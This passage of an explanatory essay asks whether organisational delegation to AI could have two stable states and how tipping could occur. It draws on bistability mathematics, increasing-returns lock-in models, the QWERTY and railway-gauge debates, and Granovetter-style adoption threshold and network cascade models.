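# Do increasing returns and adoption thresholds give delegation to AI two stable states?

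## What does it mean for delegation to AI to have two stable states?

An organisation delegates a function to AI when it transfers the function from people to an AI system and relies on what the system produces. A retailer delegates hiring when software reads and ranks the applications and rejects most of them, so that managers meet only the top few applicants. A ministry delegates part of its administration when an AI system assesses benefit claims, or drafts a regulation that officials then amend. The delegation share, written x, can be measured across organisations or across the tasks within one organisation. Here, x is the fraction of organisations that rely on AI for a given function.

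That share depends on outside conditions, such as how good AI is, how much it costs and what the law allows. A driver is a condition of this kind that changes slowly. We would ordinarily expect each value of the driver to lead to one level of delegation. If AI gets cheaper, somewhat more firms use it, and if it gets more expensive, somewhat fewer do. Under bistability, by contrast, a low level and a high level of delegation can each persist at the same price and quality, and which one holds depends on history.

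One reason to care is that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through many locally sensible decisions to hand work to AI. In their account, firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and states fear falling behind their rivals. Once people expect AI to take over a task, they stop training for it, which makes the handover even more likely. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" and list where the tipping points lie as an open research question.

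Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this type include only feedback that reinforces the trend. They leave out backlash, strikes, political conflict and the way early choices constrain later ones. Jedlička argues that if these were included, the path might branch, reverse or jump. The objection is fair, but adding mechanisms does not settle whether delegation has one stable level or two. That depends on how strong the mechanisms are, and neither paper works out the strength required.

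### A folded curve

In an invented industry, some firms would delegate hiring to AI because of its price and quality, whatever other firms did. Their fraction of all firms is the stand-alone share. It rises as AI gets better or cheaper, so it represents the driver. The remaining firms watch their competitors. While fewer than 30 per cent of firms delegate, the watchers do not react. Between 30 and 50 per cent, each further firm that delegates persuades two more. Above 50 per cent, no watchers are left to persuade.

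If the stand-alone share is 20 per cent, total delegation can stay at 20 per cent. This state is stable because if a few extra firms try AI, they drop it again and the share returns to 20. Delegation can also stay at 60 per cent, with 20 per cent of firms delegating on the merits and another 40 per cent because their competitors do. The tipping share lies between the two, at 40 per cent. If 41 per cent of firms delegate, 42 per cent have reason to (20, plus twice the 11 points above 30), so the share climbs until it reaches 60. If 39 per cent delegate, only 38 per cent have reason to, and the share falls back to 20.

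If AI slowly gets cheaper, the low state rises with the stand-alone share while the tipping share falls. The low state and the tipping share meet at 30 per cent, which is a fold point, and both disappear. Any further fall in price, however small, moves the industry to 70 per cent.

Restoring the earlier price does not undo this shift. When the stand-alone share is back at 25 per cent, total delegation is 65 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on the way up. At a stand-alone share of 10 per cent, half the industry still delegates. Delegation falls back to under 10 per cent only when the stand-alone share drops below that level and the high state reaches its own fold point. This lag is called hysteresis, which means that the driver has to go back well past the point at which the shift happened to reverse it.

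On a graph with the stand-alone share along the bottom and total delegation up the side, the low states form a line that rises from the left and stops at a stand-alone share of 30. The high states form a second line above it, starting at 10. The tipping shares form a third line, which runs back from the end of the lower line to the start of the upper one. The three lines make a single folded curve. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, use the same picture for ecosystems, the climate and signalling inside cells.

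### More than one further adoption

The range where one firm persuades two others does all the work in this example, and the point is general. Let F(x) be the fraction of firms that have reason to delegate when a fraction x already does, and let the actual share drift towards it:

dx/dt = F(x) − x

The share x stops changing wherever F(x) = x. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual condition for such a point to be stable, which is that the rate of change is zero there and falls as x rises. The slope of F, which is the number of further adoptions that one more adopter induces, must therefore be below one. If F is continuous, two stable states must have an unstable one between them, where F crosses from below x to above it and so must rise faster than x.

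A mechanism can produce two stable states by itself only if, over some range, one more adopter induces more than one further adoption. Even then, it can do so only at some values of the driver. The invented industry has such a range at every price, but when the stand-alone share is 5 per cent, its only stable state is 5 per cent adoption, and when the share is 35 per cent, its only stable state is 75 per cent adoption.

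Feedback below that strength still amplifies adoption. If each adopter induces r others, who induce r² more, and so on, the total from one initial adopter is 1/(1 − r), which is two firms when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If each firm in the invented industry persuaded 0.9 others instead of two while delegation was between 30 and 50 per cent, a rise in the stand-alone share from 30 to 32 per cent would raise total delegation from 30 to 50 per cent. Delegation would return to 30 per cent if the stand-alone share did, so this would not be a tipping point, although it would look like one.

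The number that matters is also net of the adopters each new adopter deters, so Jedlička's objection applies here. If each new adopter leads 1.3 others to adopt through competition but deters 0.5 through backlash, the net number is 0.8 and the industry has one stable state. Counting only the reinforcing loops makes it too easy to conclude that there are two.

### What bistability is not

Positive feedback, abruptness, lock-in and irreversibility overlap with bistability, but each can occur without two stable states. Discussions of AI adoption often conflate them with bistability.

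Positive feedback is any loop in which delegation leads to more delegation. Kulveit and colleagues describe one such loop, in which expected automation discourages people from training. This loop may well be real and still have a strength of only 0.3.

Abruptness describes the speed or size of a change. The industry with a strength of 0.9 changes abruptly after a small push. A large outside shock, such as a sudden collapse in the price of AI, can cause a jump without any feedback, and ordinary S-shaped growth towards a single end state is also steep in the middle.

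Lock-in means that early choices make a later change of course difficult or unlikely. A firm that signs a ten-year contract for automated screening and closes its recruitment office is locked in, but when the contract ends it may still go back to the level of delegation it would have chosen anyway. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) points out that history can affect what happens in a given year without affecting where the system settles in the long run. Bistability is a claim about the long run. Page's example is early Stuart England, where men took turns holding an elected seat. Who sat next depended on who had sat before, yet over time each man held the seat about equally often.

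Kulveit and colleagues care most about irreversibility, which does not require two stable states. If AI keeps getting better and cheaper, and nobody can undo that, the stand-alone share rises and stays up, and delegation follows it along a curve with no fold. Bistability also need not be irreversible. The industry that jumped to 70 per cent can return to low delegation if its stand-alone share falls below 10 per cent. If the steep range ran from 30 to 65 per cent, the industry could not return this way, because delegation would stay at 70 per cent even with a stand-alone share of zero.

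The difference matters for policy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on revenue from AI and rules that require human oversight of critical decisions. With one stable state, such measures lower delegation while they are in force, and their effect fades once governments lift them. With two, a modest permanent tax may barely reduce delegation from the high state, while a temporary measure that pushes the share below the tipping share would have a lasting effect. A short-lived subsidy for AI could likewise move an industry to high delegation permanently.

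### The simplest fold

The straight lines of the invented industry hide one feature of real interest. On a smooth curve, a system recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly as it nears a fold point. The smallest equation that shows this is

dx/dt = a − x²

Here x measures the level of delegation relative to the fold point, so it can be negative, and a measures how far the driver still is from the fold. In this form the system falls when it tips, and reversing the sign of x gives a jump upwards. When a is positive, the system has a stable resting point at √a and an unstable one at −√a. The two merge at a = 0, and when a is negative there are no resting points.

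If the system is pushed a small distance y from the stable state, so that x = √a + y, substituting gives dy/dt = −2√a·y − y². For small y the last term is negligible, so the disturbance dies away at the rate 2√a, which is the recovery rate. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025), a study of ocean currents, derives the same rate from the mirror image of this equation.

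Cutting a from 1 to 0.01 therefore cuts the recovery rate from 2 to 0.2. If the unit of time is a year, a disturbance that used to take about four months to halve now takes about three and a half years. The gap between the stable and unstable states also shrinks from 2 to 0.2, so a much smaller shock can tip the system. The fall of the recovery rate towards zero is called critical slowing down.

Small shocks hit an industry all the time, and slower recovery from them shows up in two statistics, so nobody has to disturb the industry deliberately and time its recovery, which would be impossible anyway. The first statistic is lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between the level at one moment and the level one time step later. It equals e^(−recovery rate × time step). With a step of one year, it rises from 0.14 to 0.82, so this year's deviation goes from being almost useless for predicting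 next year's to predicting most of it. The second is variance. Under continuous random disturbances of constant strength, variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so it rises tenfold.

The tenfold figure depends on the kind of disturbance. Scheffer and colleagues assume one shock of fixed typical size per time step, and with the same recovery rates their formula gives a rise of only about threefold. The autocorrelation is the same in both versions. Both are valid only if the fluctuations are small compared with the gap to the unstable state and the driver changes slowly. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) add that the data must be frequent and good enough to estimate the recovery rate, and note that users of the method do not always state such conditions.

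### Slowing down without two states

Recovery can also slow in a system with only one stable state, so slower recovery alone doesn't show that a system has two and is about to leave one of them. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) wrote *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* to correct that misreading. They simulated a standard model of vegetation under increasing grazing and varied one setting, the amount of vegetation the land can carry. At a value of 10, the vegetation collapses at a fold. At 5.2 it declines sharply but continuously, and at 2 it declines smoothly, with no critical point. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases. In the smooth case they rose less steeply, and the recovery rate dipped without reaching zero, but an observer with a single noisy record and nothing to compare it with would struggle to tell which case it came from.

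The equation for adoption shows why. Near a resting point, adoption recovers at a rate of one minus the slope of F. If feedback strengthens so that the slope rises from 0 to 0.9, the rate falls from 1 to 0.1, the same tenfold drop as in the fold example, but there is only one stable state throughout. Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, point out that a magnet's recovery time grows without limit at the critical temperature where it gains or loses its magnetisation, even though the magnetisation changes continuously and the change reverses when the temperature does.

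The inference also fails in the other direction, because some abrupt shifts come with no slowing down beforehand, as *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) documents. Slower recovery indicates that a system has become more sensitive to disturbance. Bistability makes the shift that follows large and hard to reverse, and the evidence for it has to come from how many further adoptions each new adopter induces, not from slower recovery.

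## Does lock-in from increasing returns amount to two stable states?

Increasing returns are the textbook reason why one adopter might bring in others. As more people use a technology, it becomes better or more useful, and so more attractive to whoever chooses next. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the consequences in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the model as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, an economy can lock itself into a technology that is not the best available, that nobody could have predicted, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily dislodge.

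That sounds a lot like bistability. But nobody in Arthur's model ever reconsiders a choice, and much of the persistence comes from that.

### Arthur's two technologies

Technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each permanently chooses A or B. Half of them, the R types, initially prefer A, and the other half, the S types, initially prefer B. The two types arrive in random order.

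For both types, a technology's payoff rises with the number of people who have already adopted it. In a table that the economic historian Puffert adapts from the 1989 article, an R type gets 10 from A and 8 from B when nobody has adopted either technology, and an S type gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff.

At first each type follows its own taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one like a running count of coin tosses. The S types' preference for B is worth 2, which a lead of 20 for A cancels. Once the lead passes 20, S types choose A as well, so everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. Likewise, everyone chooses B once B is more than 20 ahead. Arthur calls these limits absorbing barriers, and the lead is certain to cross one of them eventually. With these numbers it takes about 440 adopters on average, and the order in which they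 arrive is all that decides which technology wins.

The distance to a barrier is the initial preference divided by the gain per adopter. If S types preferred B by 4 instead of 2, A would need a lead of 40 while B still needed 20, so A would win about one time in three.

A subsidy for B works only if it comes early. Just past the barrier, S types prefer A by 0.1, so a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would make them choose B again. A hundred adopters later, the subsidy would have to exceed 10, which was B's full value to them at the start.

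Increasing returns do not always lead to lock-in. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if their gains from experience run out at different levels. If payoffs fall with adoption, because a popular technology bids up the price of its inputs, the barriers push the count back towards the middle and the market splits evenly.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is an even simpler model of the same process. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If red stands for A, the chance that the next adopter picks A equals x, A's share of all adoptions so far.

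The share eventually settles. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the classic result that if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100 per cent. The early draws have the most influence on the final share. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour instead, the final share lands between 43 and 57 per cent about 95 times in 100.

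Pemantle notes that economists have also called this lock-in. Yet the urn does not have two stable states, because no share of red balls attracts it. If someone adds enough red balls to move the share from 60 to 65 per cent, nothing tends to bring it back to 60.

In a more general urn, the next adopter picks A with probability f(x), where x is A's current share. Here f plays the same role as F in the invented hiring industry. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987) showed in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* that such urns converge to the stable fixed points of f. According to a theorem quoted in *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026), if f is smooth, the share settles where f(x) = x and the slope of f is at most one. The basic urn is the borderline case, since f(x) = x and the slope is exactly one everywhere.

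It is fragile because it is on the borderline. Pemantle discusses a variant in which each draw adds, say, 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other. The slope drops to 0.998, and the share now converges to one half whatever happened early on, but extremely slowly. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) gives a decay formula for urns of this kind, which implies that the urn has to grow by a factor of about 10^150 for the share's typical distance from one half to halve. In practice, anyone watching this urn would call it locked in, although it has only one stable state.

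A simple f with the steep stretch that two stable states need is

f(x) = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²)

Here an option with twice as many users as the other is four times as likely to be the next choice. At a share of 60 per cent, the next adopter picks A with probability 0.69, so A's share tends to rise. At 40 per cent the probability is 0.31, so the share tends to fall. The probability f(x) equals the share x at 0, one half and 1. The slope of f is 2x(1 − x)/(x² + (1 − x)²)², which is zero at both ends and 2 in the middle, so the ends are stable and one half is the tipping share.

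The square causes the lock-in. If an option's appeal grows less than proportionally with its number of users, both options survive. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, trace how monopoly emerges as feedback goes from weaker to stronger than proportional.

In real choices, f often isn't steep enough for lock-in. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The marginal majority effect* that several experiments designed to allow social influence ended in self-correction instead of lock-in. In experiments that Franchini reviews, researchers gave one answer to a question an artificial lead of roughly 110 choices to 10, but less appealing answers could still lose that lead. Popularity made them more attractive, but not enough to keep them popular. Gelastopoulos and colleagues attribute lock-in to an extra jump in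 an option's appeal when it overtakes its rival, and f is as steep as it can be at a jump.

### When adopters can change their minds

After n adoptions, the next one changes A's share by (f(x) − x)/(n + 1) on average. At a share of 60 per cent, that is 0.09 percentage points after 100 adoptions and 0.0009 points after 10,000. The share in the urn becomes harder to move as adoptions accumulate, because nobody leaves and each newcomer is a smaller part of the total. It also recovers more slowly from disturbances, which could be mistaken for a warning of a shift when no fold point is near.

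Organisations that delegate work to AI can stop. Contracts run out and managers review what they pay for. Suppose that each organisation reviews its choice at a steady rate r, and that x is now A's share of current users. In a short time dt, a fraction r·dt of organisations review, of which x used A before and f(x) use it afterwards. So

dx/dt = r(f(x) − x)

This system has the same resting points as the urn, with the same stability. But the pull towards the stable ones doesn't weaken with age as it does in the urn, so with the squared f the system is fully bistable.

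The difference shows when conditions change. Suppose 10,000 organisations have chosen A and every new choice from today goes to B. In the urn, A's share falls to one half only after another 10,000 adoptions. If organisations review their choices every two years on average, it falls to one half in about 17 months. A's share falls slowly in the urn because past choices stay in the count, and this would happen whatever the shape of f. Where organisations can reconsider, prolonged resistance to change has to come from f, which means from what other organisations are doing now.

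The squared f is also an odd model of delegation, because an option that nobody uses attracts nobody, however good it is. The low state therefore never disappears, and there is no fold point. Some organisations would surely use AI even if no one else did. Suppose, then, that x is the fraction of organisations that rely on AI, and that one organisation in five judges AI purely on its merits while the rest follow f. If half of the independent judges favour AI, delegation can settle at 11 or 89 per cent, with a tipping share of 50 per cent. The low state disappears only when 88 per cent of the independent judges favour AI. Once delegation is high, it stays high until fewer than 12 per cent of them do.

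That is strong hysteresis, but it depends on few organisations deciding independently. If more than half did, the overall slope would be below one everywhere and only one stable state would remain. Franchini describes the same effect in a model where wealth generates more wealth. With squared returns to capital, two equally able people drift towards extreme inequality if capital is their only income. If equal wages make up more than half of their income, an even split becomes stable.

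### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous alleged case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in the 1980s that it won because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices then had a reason to buy QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and students had a reason to learn QWERTY because offices owned those machines. Few typists ever adopted the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, although it did far better in the tests David cited.

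Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that those tests were dubious. They said that better studies found an advantage for Dvorak of 2 to 6 per cent at most, and that the gains would never cover the cost of retraining typists. They also said that typists on other keyboards had won well-known contests and that typewriter makers competed hard on features. Puffert, who sides mostly with David, answers that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the typing schools. They argued that makers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives.

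Liebowitz and Margolis had a better and more general objection than the quarrel about typing speeds, which is that foresight and ownership can prevent lock-in to an inferior technology. In a variation of Arthur's model, all adopters are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Everyone picks A, although B would be worth more after 30 adoptions. But if someone owned B, they could pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 to make up the shortfall, and earn it all back by the forty-first.

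Defenders of path dependence reply that nobody has such a table in advance, and that foresight is worst for new technologies. Castaldi and Dosi, in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, go further and complain that the argument rationalises any observed outcome as an equilibrium.

I agree with Liebowitz and Margolis about typing speeds and with David's defenders about foresight, but neither point settles whether there are two stable states.

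The dispute is mostly about whether the market settled on an inferior keyboard. Bistability requires that a different choice could have sustained itself under the same conditions, whether or not it was better. The success of one keyboard is poor evidence for that because, as Castaldi and Dosi point out, social scientists usually observe only one history.

Railway gauges are better evidence, because different regions had different histories. Puffert traces the common gauge of 1,435 millimetres to the mine tramway where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Engineers elsewhere chose other widths, and later lines nearly always copied the lines they connected to. Australia and Argentina each still have three regional standards. Neighbouring regions with similar trains and traffic have kept different gauges for over a century, as we would expect if there were several stable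 states.

Britain's small coal wagons are harder to interpret. One historian estimates that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent, but only after the railways had replaced a large proportion of the small ones. The small wagons lasted until the state nationalised the railways and collieries after the Second World War. Nationalisation may have pushed the share of larger wagons past a tipping point, but it also changed who owned the wagons, so the old state may instead have stopped being stable.

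### One supplier, or AI at all

In all these cases, people were choosing between versions of something they were going to use anyway. Nobody in the QWERTY dispute thought offices might go back to handwriting. Arthur's model has the same limit, because both A and B are better than the technology they replace. Applied to AI, the model describes how firms might end up with the same supplier, but it assumes that they delegate.

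A firm can have one kind of lock-in without the other. If a firm's main AI supplier closed and the firm moved to a competitor within a month, it was never locked in to the supplier, but it may well be locked in to delegating. A high cost of switching suppliers is therefore not evidence that the firm could not return to using people.

Switching costs would not produce a tipping share by themselves, even if they applied to people as well. Suppose switching in either direction costs a firm the equivalent of €3,000 a year. A firm that would gain €2,000 a year from AI does not start using it, and a firm that already uses AI keeps it even when it loses €2,000 a year. An industry of such firms can settle at many levels of delegation and stays roughly where events leave it, like the basic Pólya urn.

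Shared standards weaken lock-in to a single supplier but strengthen lock-in to the technology as a whole. When Sony and JVC failed to agree on a videocassette format, rental shops stocked more films for the format with more users, and Sony eventually withdrew Betamax. The makers of compact discs agreed on one format from the start, so each new user made the discs more useful to everyone, whichever company had made the player. If AI products connect to company software through a shared standard, customers can change supplier easily, and every firm that prepares its records for AI makes delegation easier for the firms it deals with.

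AI systems that deal with one another could create a stronger feedback. The closest case in Puffert's survey is in farming. Some farmers control pests with predatory insects, but pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields can make this impossible, so a farmer surrounded by sprayers has to spray. Similarly, if an insurer's customers and repair shops all use AI designed for replies within seconds, an office of human clerks may become unworkable. Other firms' choices then make the alternative to AI worse, as well as making AI better. The farming lock-in was local, and new pests or resistance to pesticides sometimes broke it.

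Trained staff matter for delegation to AI as trained typists did for QWERTY. People who know how to supervise AI make it cheaper for the next employer to delegate, and much of their skill should carry over between AI suppliers. Going back also becomes more expensive as fewer people can do the work without AI.

Competition may correct a bad choice of AI supplier, because an AI company can sell below cost to win customers from another. But the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is mostly missing for the practice of having people do the work, because nobody owns that practice and so no company could subsidise it through a bad decade and collect the profits later.

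### Improvement that does not depend on adopters

Suppose that delegating claims is worth €4,000 a year more to an insurer when every other insurer does it than when none does, and that the gain rises evenly with adoption. Suppose also that insurers' costs of delegating are spread evenly over a range of €10,000. Each additional percentage point of adoption then adds €40 to the gain, which is enough for another 0.4 per cent of insurers to delegate. The slope is therefore 0.4, and there is only one stable state. For there to be two stable states, the gain from others' adoption would have to be larger than the whole €10,000 spread in costs.

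That gain is easy to overestimate because AI improves while adoption grows. If delegation became €12,000 more valuable as it spread from no insurers to all of them, the slope would appear to be 1.2. But if €8,000 of that came from research and computing power, and would have arrived anyway, the true slope is 0.4. Arthur deliberately left out such improvement and let payoffs depend only on the number of adopters. This is a serious omission for AI. Firms get better models whether or not their neighbours use AI, so this improvement should be counted in the driver rather than the slope.

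Adopters do pay for some of the research, and developers learn from how people use their products. This feedback is close to zero for a single industry, because a few hundred insurers hardly affect a large AI developer's budget, but it could be considerable across the whole economy. Even then, it depends on past use, whereas the benefit of dealing with other firms' AI depends on how many firms use AI today. If half the insurers went back to human clerks, that benefit would shrink at once, but the models would remain as good as they were.

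## When do adoption thresholds turn a small change into a mass shift?

Suppose an insurer would lose €1,000 a year if it alone delegated its claims to AI, but the value of delegating rises in proportion to the share of other insurers that delegate, by up to €4,000 a year. The insurer breaks even once a quarter of the others have delegated, so its adoption threshold, the share of others that must adopt before it will, is one quarter. An insurer with higher costs has a higher threshold, and one that profits from AI whatever the others do has a threshold of zero.

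How thresholds vary within a group can matter more than their average. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used riots to show this, but he meant the model to apply to any choice between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each, such as whether to strike, migrate or adopt a new technology. His thresholds reflect all of a person's reasons for acting, so somebody with a lot to lose from an arrest has a high riot threshold even if they have no interest in fitting in.

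Let F(x) be the share of actors whose threshold is at most x. If a share x has joined so far, everyone with a threshold up to x joins next, so the share moves to F(x). As in the invented hiring industry, the share settles where F(x) = x and the slope of F is below one. Unlike in that example, anyone who knew every firm's threshold could draw F.

### A riot that hangs on one person

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

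If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends after the window breaks, because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Both outcomes are fragile. Evenly spaced thresholds give F a slope of one, the same borderline case as the basic Pólya urn. If a bystander in the second crowd broke another window on a whim, there would be two rioters, so the people with threshold 2 would join and the riot would grow to 100. The one-rioter outcome is therefore hardly stable. The example shows how sensitive a threshold process can be, but bistability requires two states that can each withstand some disturbance.

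Chance differences in who is present have a similar effect. Granovetter considers a city in which 1 per cent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and random crowds of 100 gather there. About 37 per cent of the crowds contain nobody with a threshold of zero, and another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody who would follow. About half the crowds therefore produce one rioter at most, while others from the same city riot on a large scale. Likewise, if one industry of 100 firms delegates heavily and a similar one does not, the reason may be that the second lacks one or two firms with low thresholds. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that either industry could sustain both levels of delegation.

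### A slightly wider bell curve

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. He kept the average threshold of 100 people at 25 and varied only the standard deviation, or how widely the thresholds spread around that average. As the spread increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

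Granovetter saw no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, but the shape of F provides a mechanical one. With a standard deviation of 10, F(x) equals x at three points: a stable state with less than 1 per cent of the crowd rioting, a tipping share of about 14 per cent, and a stable state near 100 per cent. A wider spread adds people with very low thresholds, who start riots. The low state therefore rises while the tipping share falls, and the two meet in a fold point at about 6 per cent when the standard deviation reaches 12.2. Beyond that standard deviation, a riot that starts from zero keeps growing until nearly everyone has joined.

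For delegation, a change in the average threshold is a more natural trigger than a change in the spread, because the average falls as AI gets better or cheaper. Suppose the standard deviation stays at 12.2 percentage points and firms drop AI whenever the share of users falls below their threshold. An industry with low adoption then tips to high adoption when the average threshold falls to 25 per cent, and tips back only when the average rises to 75 per cent. This hysteresis would make a shift very hard to undo, even without contracts or retraining costs.

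Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with a bell curve of thresholds at the critical spread, but made two changes. People could stop rioting, and they mistakenly acted against their own threshold about 3 per cent of the time on average. Without these changes, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the random crowds of 100, and the rest stalled. With them, all the crowds converged on full participation within about 25 rounds.

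Macy and Evtushenko call it a paradox that randomness in individuals makes the group more predictable. The result is less puzzling if we treat the mistakes as extra spread in thresholds, as smooth models with random preferences also do. In a large crowd, the mistakes change F about as much as raising the standard deviation from 12.2 to 15 would. That is well past the fold point, where the low state no longer exists, so no crowd can get stuck there for long. Crowds of ten remained unpredictable, partly because chance differences in who is present matter more in a small group.

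### Which distributions have two stable states

The slope of F is the density of thresholds, meaning the percentage of actors who join when the share of adopters rises by one percentage point. Two stable states again require a range of adoption levels where such a rise leads more than 1 per cent of actors to join.

Delegation has only one stable state when thresholds are spread evenly. Suppose 10 per cent of firms always delegate, 30 per cent never do, and the other 60 per cent have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent adoption. Each percentage-point rise in adoption then leads another 0.6 per cent of firms to delegate, and delegation settles at 25 per cent from any starting level. In general, with evenly spread thresholds, it settles at the share of firms that always delegate divided by the share that either always or never do.

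When firms' adoption thresholds follow a bell curve, adoption has two stable states only if the curve is narrow enough and its average is in the right range. With a standard deviation above about 40 percentage points, there is one stable state whatever the average. At 30 points, there are two if the average threshold is between about 45 and 55 per cent, and at 12.2 points, if it is between 25 and 75 per cent. Firms with similar thresholds are more likely to get stuck because they are all waiting for one another. A slightly wider spread can therefore trigger a jump from one stable state to the other, but only if the thresholds were close enough together to create two.

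According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling found at about the same time as Granovetter that smooth distributions of preferences can have several equilibria.

Granovetter considers the model effectively falsified if most people have a threshold of 0 or 100 per cent, because their behaviour then does not depend on anyone else's. He cites the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain.

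Some organisations will never delegate a given function, and Granovetter's original model handles them awkwardly. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping*, split the population into people who certainly act, people who might act if enough others do, and people who never act. Their equation has two stable states, with fold points and hysteresis, only if at least roughly half the population might ever act. The jump from the low state then happens when about 15 to 22 per cent certainly act, which is close to the size of committed minority that has tipped groups in experiments. If fewer than roughly half might ever act, participation changes smoothly. If this carries over to delegation, a law requiring human judgement in more than half of an industry's firms could rule out a jump, even if the other firms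 remained as keen to copy one another.

### When one neighbour is enough

People in Granovetter's basic model respond to the whole crowd, but a hospital deciding whether AI should read its scans probably looks at a handful of hospitals it knows. The sociologist Duncan Watts modelled such limited views. In his model, an actor adopts when a given fraction of its neighbours, meaning the actors it pays attention to, have adopted.

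Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, calls an actor vulnerable if one adopting neighbour is enough to make it adopt. With a threshold of 0.18, an actor is vulnerable if it has at most five neighbours, because one neighbour in five is 20 per cent and one in six is only 17 per cent.

A single first adopter, or seed, can set off a cascade through a very large network when

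Σ k(k − 1) · v(k) · p(k) > z

Here p(k) is the share of actors with k links, v(k) is the chance that such an actor is vulnerable, and z is the average number of links. The factor k appears because a random link is more likely to lead to a well-connected actor. The factor k − 1 counts the other neighbours whom that actor can influence. Dividing the sum by z gives a growth factor, the average number of new vulnerable adopters that each vulnerable adopter brings in. This number must exceed one, which is the earlier requirement of more than one further adoption, now applied to the first few adopters.

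Suppose links form at random and every threshold is 0.18, so only actors with five or fewer links are vulnerable. With an average of four links, the sum is 6.94, and dividing by four gives a growth factor of 1.73, which makes cascades possible. With an average of six links, the sum is 5.44 and the growth factor is 0.91, so a single seed's influence dies out.

More links therefore help adoption spread only up to a point. At an average of one link per actor, the growth factor is 0.98 because the network is too fragmented. It peaks at about 1.9 near three links, then falls below one again at about 5.8 links because each adopter is too small a share of an actor's neighbours.

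The limit is exact only for an infinitely large network. Watts simulated 1,000 actors with an average of 6.14 links, and in one of 1,000 trials a seed still set off a cascade through the whole network. Just inside the limit, cascades are rare but very large. They start among vulnerable actors, and once enough of those have adopted, the others see several adopters at once and follow. An observer who watched hundreds of attempts fail could wrongly conclude that the network was stable.

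A growth factor above one means that the low state is not stable, because adoption stays low only until a seed lands in the right place. A cascade from one seed is therefore evidence against bistability under those conditions. Two stable states are more likely where single seeds fail and larger groups succeed. Wiedermann and colleagues simulated a network of this kind, with an average of ten links, in which people acted once more than 20 per cent of their neighbours did. The growth factor for a single seed is below 0.03. Yet when about 5 per cent of the population was certain to act, almost everyone willing to act did so, although that was only 56 per cent of the population. Delegation may therefore fail to spread through an industry from one firm but spread if fifty firms adopt it.

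### Simple and complex contagion

A disease or a rumour can spread through a single contact, which makes it a simple contagion. A practice that people adopt only after several of their contacts have done so is a complex contagion. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argue that long ties, such as a friendship between people in distant towns, carry simple contagions quickly into new groups but do little to spread complex ones, because a person at the far end of the tie sees only one adopter. Complex contagions spread better through clusters, where a person's neighbours also know one another and several of them can adopt together.

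Delegation to AI could spread through a single contact or only after several. A small firm may start using AI to draft its invoices after hearing about it from one acquaintance. A hospital that faces lawsuits over missed tumours will probably wait until several similar hospitals rely on AI to read scans. An industry association with members everywhere would speed up adoption for invoices, while a tight regional group might speed it up more for scans.

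### Copying winners and copying the crowd

Firms may care more about who has adopted than about how many have. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulates 1,000 firms over 100 periods under three adoption rules. In the first, each firm has a fixed chance of adopting a digital technology in each period, whatever other firms do. In the second, a firm copies the crowd, adopting when the share of its neighbours that are digital reaches its threshold. In the third, it copies successful peers, counting only the neighbours with a higher valuation than its own.

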